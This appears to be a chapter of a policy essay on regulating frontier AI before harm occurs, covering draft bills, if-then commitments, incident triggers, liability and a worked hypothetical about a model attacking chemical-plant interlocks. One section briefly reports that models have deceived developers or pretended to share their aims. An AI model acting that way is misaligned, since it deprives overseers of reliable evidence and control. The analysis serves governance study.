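Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the draft bill the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft partly accounts for that harm, since the court can't block anything without finding a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. But a risk to 60 people and a risk to 60 million would both meet that threshold, and the only harm the judge would then be told to consider is the harm done by the order.

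After a controlled trial, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 helps novices make a biological weapon, and that was enough for the company to add safeguards. A similar finding about a new model might support a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, but it would probably not satisfy a judge who owes Commerce no deference and takes "imminent" in its everyday sense. Before an unprecedented failure happens, the evidence will nearly always show only that nobody can rule it out, so a standard this high would rarely stop one in time.

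The best argument for the draft is that governments make mistakes and can act in bad faith. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company the executive branch has targeted, and thinks the draft reads like self-protection. A Secretary of Commerce with a grudge could do a lot of damage with a 45-day order, even if a court later threw it out. Requiring proof first makes such wrongful orders less likely, but it also means the government will fail to act on more real dangers. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

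Evaluators would produce most of the evidence under both bills. Anthropic's draft lets a developer pay its evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, and the FRONTIER Act similarly lets developers pay their compliance auditors. The bills differ more on licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warns that without it, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, which gives it a reason to be thorough.

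The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. Evaluators would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Taken literally, this test would let a model that brings $20 billion in benefits carry up to a 4 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster. The test also relies on the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore. And officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but never lower it, so if better methods let somebody train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, that model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

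Anthropic defended its draft as a set of "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise the text after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company mainly promised to change the wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections, but he did not commit the company to a lower standard of proof.

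The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly as well. In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft was law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

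## Rules that act before harm and rules that produce evidence

Lawmakers who can't agree on how much evidence a rule needs can pass rules that produce evidence, or decide in advance what they will do if a particular kind of evidence appears. Kolt traces the underlying problem to David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easiest to control early, when nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, control has become slow and expensive.

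### Rules about how developers work

A ban on a food ingredient limits what a company may sell, while a nutrition label only affects how it sells it. Casper and colleagues use this comparison to separate substantive regulation, such as the ban, from process regulation, such as the label. They list fifteen goals for process rules on AI. Governments could, for example, require developers to:

- register their most capable models, including ones they never release
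- let independent assessors test the models and report what they find
- report regularly on how people use the models after release
- document how they would shut a model down

The rules apply to a developer once it spends enough money or uses enough computation on a model, even if there is no evidence of danger. Regulators then get information that only the company had.

Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw creates evidence for a future lawsuit, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about this. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the Ford Pinto case, as one in which internal communication about risk counted against the company. If every developer has to document its risks, none gains an advantage by staying silent. Courts could also compare a defendant's documents with its competitors',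 so a company that checked less than its rivals would look careless. In February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared gave courts this role. The EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen goals and the United States one, though California and New York have since added several.

Apart from the burden on small developers, the main objection is regulatory creep. Companies fear that the information they hand over will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society hardly needs protection from knowing what it consumes. They are right in principle, but the fifteen goals mostly produce information about risks. Only one of them, the reports on use after release, would also cover a model's impacts, which could include benefits. A regulator with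 many risk reports and little information about benefits could easily overreact.

Process rules also fail when nobody reads the documents, and they can't stop a release. A developer can accurately report that its model is dangerous and then put it on sale. Reports of near misses are still rare. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

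### If-then rules

An if-then rule is a measure agreed in advance that takes effect when specified evidence appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, gives an example in which the "tripwire capability" is a model's ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Developers test for this ability, and if a model has it, they must add safeguards against misuse and theft before going further. Models without it do not need these expensive safeguards.

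Someone who expects the tripwire to be crossed next year and someone who expects it never to be crossed can support the same rule, because the sceptic expects it to require only testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out in 2024 that the blueprint from Rishi Bommasani's group, which called for a high standard of evidence, closely resembled this idea.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. A survey of twelve such policies by METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Anterola and colleagues, who cite the survey, show how much the wording varies. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's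 threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would probably cause, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Companies also rely heavily on private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of what can go wrong. The company had promised not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause.

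Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, though more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case. It added that one company alone might be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards.

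Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a list of public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, so a critic could fairly answer that the promise was meant to bind the company in the same way. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

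Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite.

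One argument they report applies to any rule that would force a company to pause when its model crosses a threshold. The company has a strong reason not to find that the model has crossed it, and an ambiguous test makes that easier. The obvious remedy is for someone else to run the test and decide the result, but under the new policy Anthropic still does most of this itself, and outsiders have to review its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February the company set a goal of building an internal method for breaking its own weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to try. In October it announced that it had met the goal, nearly three months early. That may well be true, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

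On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can pause without having promised to. But nobody could have predicted this pause from a published threshold, and no outsider can hold the company to it. The pause also covers release, not development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

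*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, makes a different complaint. It argues that if people had written triggers in 2020, they would have included AI that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. Models have now done these things or come close, and development has continued. The post is right that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, much as NASA got used to burned O-rings. But the 2020 triggers may not have been good ones, because a model that deceives testers in a staged experiment may be far from able to do so with serious consequences. A trigger that specifies a test and a score is harder to reinterpret later than one that describes a general worry.

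Laws can make a company's promise harder to change. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that their models haven't reached. They go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they submit their frameworks to the AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change. Companies still write their own thresholds and can loosen them, but not secretly. A $1 million fine is much less than a delayed release would cost the largest developers.

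### Triggers that start before anyone is hurt

Public health officials rarely wait for a count of victims. Under the World Health Organization's 2005 rules, a government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza strain within 24 hours. Gomez and colleagues want similar triggers for AI, and they consider one justified when three conditions hold:

- The time available to intervene is short.
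- Severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single organization can see both the danger and the harm that results.

Their list covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. The last condition is the most persuasive because a developer can see the dangerous conversation but not the user's laboratory.

Read strictly, the middle condition would exclude the example it most needs to cover. Most people who coax a model into explaining how to grow a pathogen will probably never try it, so harm is unlikely in any one case. A test based on the size of the expected harm would work better, since a small chance of a pandemic can be worth reporting.

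A detector that looks for these events will also produce false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a million. That makes 100 false reports a day, so officials would have to read about a hundred reports to find one real case. Detectors miss incidents too. In an analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI.

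A list can only contain dangers that someone has foreseen. Before 2005, the WHO's rules required reports of just three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which was not on the list, appeared in southern China in late 2002, and the Chinese authorities did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. The revised rules therefore also cover unlisted events. A government must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Gomez and colleagues dropped novelty from their own criteria, but the WHO's second criterion suggests they should have kept it, at least as one sign among several.

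Reporting can also hurt whoever reports. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. An AI developer that reports a near miss may expect bad headlines and a falling share price. Aviation deals with this through a no-blame principle, which means investigators study near misses to prevent accidents rather than to punish anyone.

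### Tolerances for harm that never stops

A trigger designed for single events doesn't suit continuous harm, such as psychological harm from chatbots, because it would go off constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues propose instead tracking such harm against a baseline, as payment companies do with fraud losses. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption is intolerable. For AI, the signal would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

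Companies would first have to agree on categories. OpenAI publishes the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for their potential to undermine users' own judgment and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. These figures can't be added together because they measure different things. Developers would then have to replace occasional studies with continuous monitoring before anyone could set sensible limits. Gomez and colleagues expect reliable baselines to need sustained data collection, probably combined across companies.

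Suppose OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent became the baseline and a regulator set the limit 10 percent above it. OpenAI would exceed the limit if about 50,000 more people a week showed warning signs, but also if it improved its detector and found more of the existing cases. To avoid penalizing better detection, the regulator would have to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while.

A slow rise is harder to catch, because a rate that grows 2 percent a month never breaks a limit of 10 percent growth a month, yet it doubles in three years. Comparing the rate to a fixed baseline would catch this, but the baseline may already include a lot of harm. Robert Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural because everyone he measured had some. Setting a tolerance after hundreds of millions of people have adopted chatbots could repeat his mistake.

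### Liability for a disaster nobody could pay for

Liability can address failures that haven't happened yet, even though courts usually act after harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it doesn't need a regulator to tell it how. This incentive is limited because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $100 million. If the developer is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. A self-interested developer would refuse to spend $2 million on a safeguard worth about $100 million to everyone else. Insurance doesn't solve this, because no insurer could cover the damage either.

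The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen. A court would do this when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the court can compensate, and the same kind of failure could have caused an uninsurable disaster. If the flaw has a 1 in 5 chance of causing such a smaller accident first, punitive damages of $495 million for that accident would add $99 million (495 ÷ 5) to the developer's expected costs, making the total equal to the expected loss to society.

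A court would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, and it would have no better way of doing so than anyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection to such probabilities applies at least as strongly when a court uses them to make one defendant pay half a billion dollars. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the injured worker received $2 million, the award in the example would be nearly 250 times that. Weil's scheme would probably need new legislation, and even that might not settle the constitutional question. Heavy liability also gives companies more reason to avoid recording dangers, so it works better alongside mandatory documentation.

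The scheme depends above all on small failures coming first. Frequent minor accidents would give courts many chances to make developers pay for the larger risk. If the first failure is the disaster, courts will have had no earlier case in which to do this. Weil's rule would therefore do little to deter a developer that knew its product would fail this way.

### Asilomar, a precaution that relaxed

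In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried that it might escape and spread cancer. No one had fallen ill, but in July 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

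In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger, from ordinary care for low-risk work to sealed laboratories for high-risk work. They also asked for biological containment, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

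The guidelines were strict partly because nobody had data, and scientists then collected some. Specialists concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. This was close to the experiment people had feared. NIH loosened the guidelines substantially in the late 1970s and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as an overreaction.

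He may have been right about the danger, but the precaution was a small burden given the uncertainty. It delayed some experiments by a few years, and American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. The precaution could also be ended on evidence, because the agency that set the restrictions paid for research on whether they were necessary. The Food and Drug Administration's pause on food irradiation, by contrast, lasted more than a decade.

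AI is harder to treat this way. The feared bacterium could be built and tested in a sealed room, and a result from 1977 was still true in 1980. Results about an AI model go out of date when the next model arrives, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial. NIH could also threaten to cut off a scientist's funding, while the leading AI companies raise their own money. The biologists were also judging their own field, and they paid little attention to weapons or ethics. A modern version would need to include outsiders and set a deadline for reviewing each restriction.

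### The American government steps in

In June 2026 the United States acted more directly. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but expressly did not create a licence requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the combination as licensing in practice.

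Early access is a sensible way to get evidence, since officials can test a model before it has any record. But the public has seen little of how the framework operates, and The Information reported that in early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials use the same tests for every company or what result would lead them to block a model.

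Officials present their approach as cooperation. In September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed a voluntary accord that day on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarizing part of the terms as "police yourselves". Amodei views the accord more favorably because it encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.

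The best defence of the June withdrawal is that it lasted only 19 days. A short suspension imposes a far smaller burden than a ban, so it can be justified under the break-even formula on much weaker evidence. But a government can make that argument about any suspension, and without seeing the evidence, nobody can tell whether a suspension is well founded or motivated by a grudge. Other developers also can't learn from a secret finding what they need to fix.

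### Using several rules at once

Any of these rules can fail, so Kolt recommends a portfolio. "Algorithmic preparedness", his plan for unforeseen AI disasters, has five principles. Regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use varied strategies that don't all fail for the same reason, choose rules that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new rules, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

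Combining rules gives more protection when their failures are unrelated. If three rules each miss 30 percent of dangerous models and their failures are unrelated, only 2.7 percent of dangerous models will get past all three. If all three rely on the same test run by the developer, they could miss the same 30 percent. Company thresholds, risk reports and the EU's risk levels depend heavily on developers' own tests, so combining them may add less protection than it seems to.

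Kolt's fourth principle unusually treats rules as things to test. His example is a scheme that pays people to find dangerous flaws in AI systems. Regulators would randomly assign participants to different rewards, compare the results with ordinary incident reports, and secretly plant some flaws to see whether anyone found them. Few governments work this way, though planting known flaws is one of the few ways to measure how much a reporting system misses.

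### One capability, from first test to relaxed rules

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a simulated chemical plant's control network and switch off the safety interlocks in 3 of 10 attempts. A skilled team of human hackers reached the safety controllers of a real petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, but suppose no AI model has ever attacked a plant. A regulator who waited for recorded harm from AI would have no evidence to act on.

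Process rules apply because of the amount of computation used in training. The developer has already registered the model and must now record the result in its risk assessment. An outside assessor repeats the test with a larger computing budget and gets 6 successes in 10. The government knows about the capability in April, when it otherwise might not, but nothing yet prevents a release.

The developer's own if-then rule requires strict access controls when the model's success rate is clearly above 5 percent. Three successes in ten attempts are just enough to show this statistically, and the assessor's six are far more than enough. The company limits the model to security firms it has checked. A competitor is about to release a similar model to everyone, and some executives want to raise the threshold to 50 percent. They could, but in California they would have to publish their reasons, and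 the assessor's result would still be above the new threshold.

Under a framework like the one from June 2026, officials would also have the model for up to 30 days before release. They could use that time to warn plant operators and tell them what to fix. If officials instead suspended the model without publishing their results, the competitor would not know that its own model needed the same test.

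In June, thieves get into a security firm's account and use the model to attack a working plant. The model switches off one interlock before an operator notices, and no gas escapes. The model's developer probably has no duty to report this under Article 55 of the AI Act or SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive the developer. The incident doesn't clearly count as help with a chemical weapon on Gomez and colleagues' list, though their near-miss check would produce an alert. The developer would have to report it under the WHO's four questions, because the attack is unusual and could spread to other countries.

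In July, tolerance monitoring detects a jump in security firms' questions to the model about interlocks, from the usual 40 a week to 95. The developer checks and finds a second stolen account, but a small leak has already injured a worker. A court awards $2 million. Under Weil's proposal, it would add damages for the forty-plant disaster that the same weakness could have caused, and the lawyers would spend most of the trial arguing about how likely that disaster was. If the thieves had attacked all forty plants in June, the near-miss report, the monitoring and the lawsuit would all have come too late, and only the rules that started from the March test could have prevented the disaster.

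By the following spring, every plant has a device that keeps the valves shut until a person approves opening them. The assessor tests the model 100 times against a simulated plant with the device, and the model fails every time. By the rule of three, its success rate in the simulation is probably below about 3 percent. The developer then opens the model to ordinary customers, just as NIH loosened its guidelines once the mice stayed healthy. In May the developer finishes training a stronger model, and the assessor starts the tests again.
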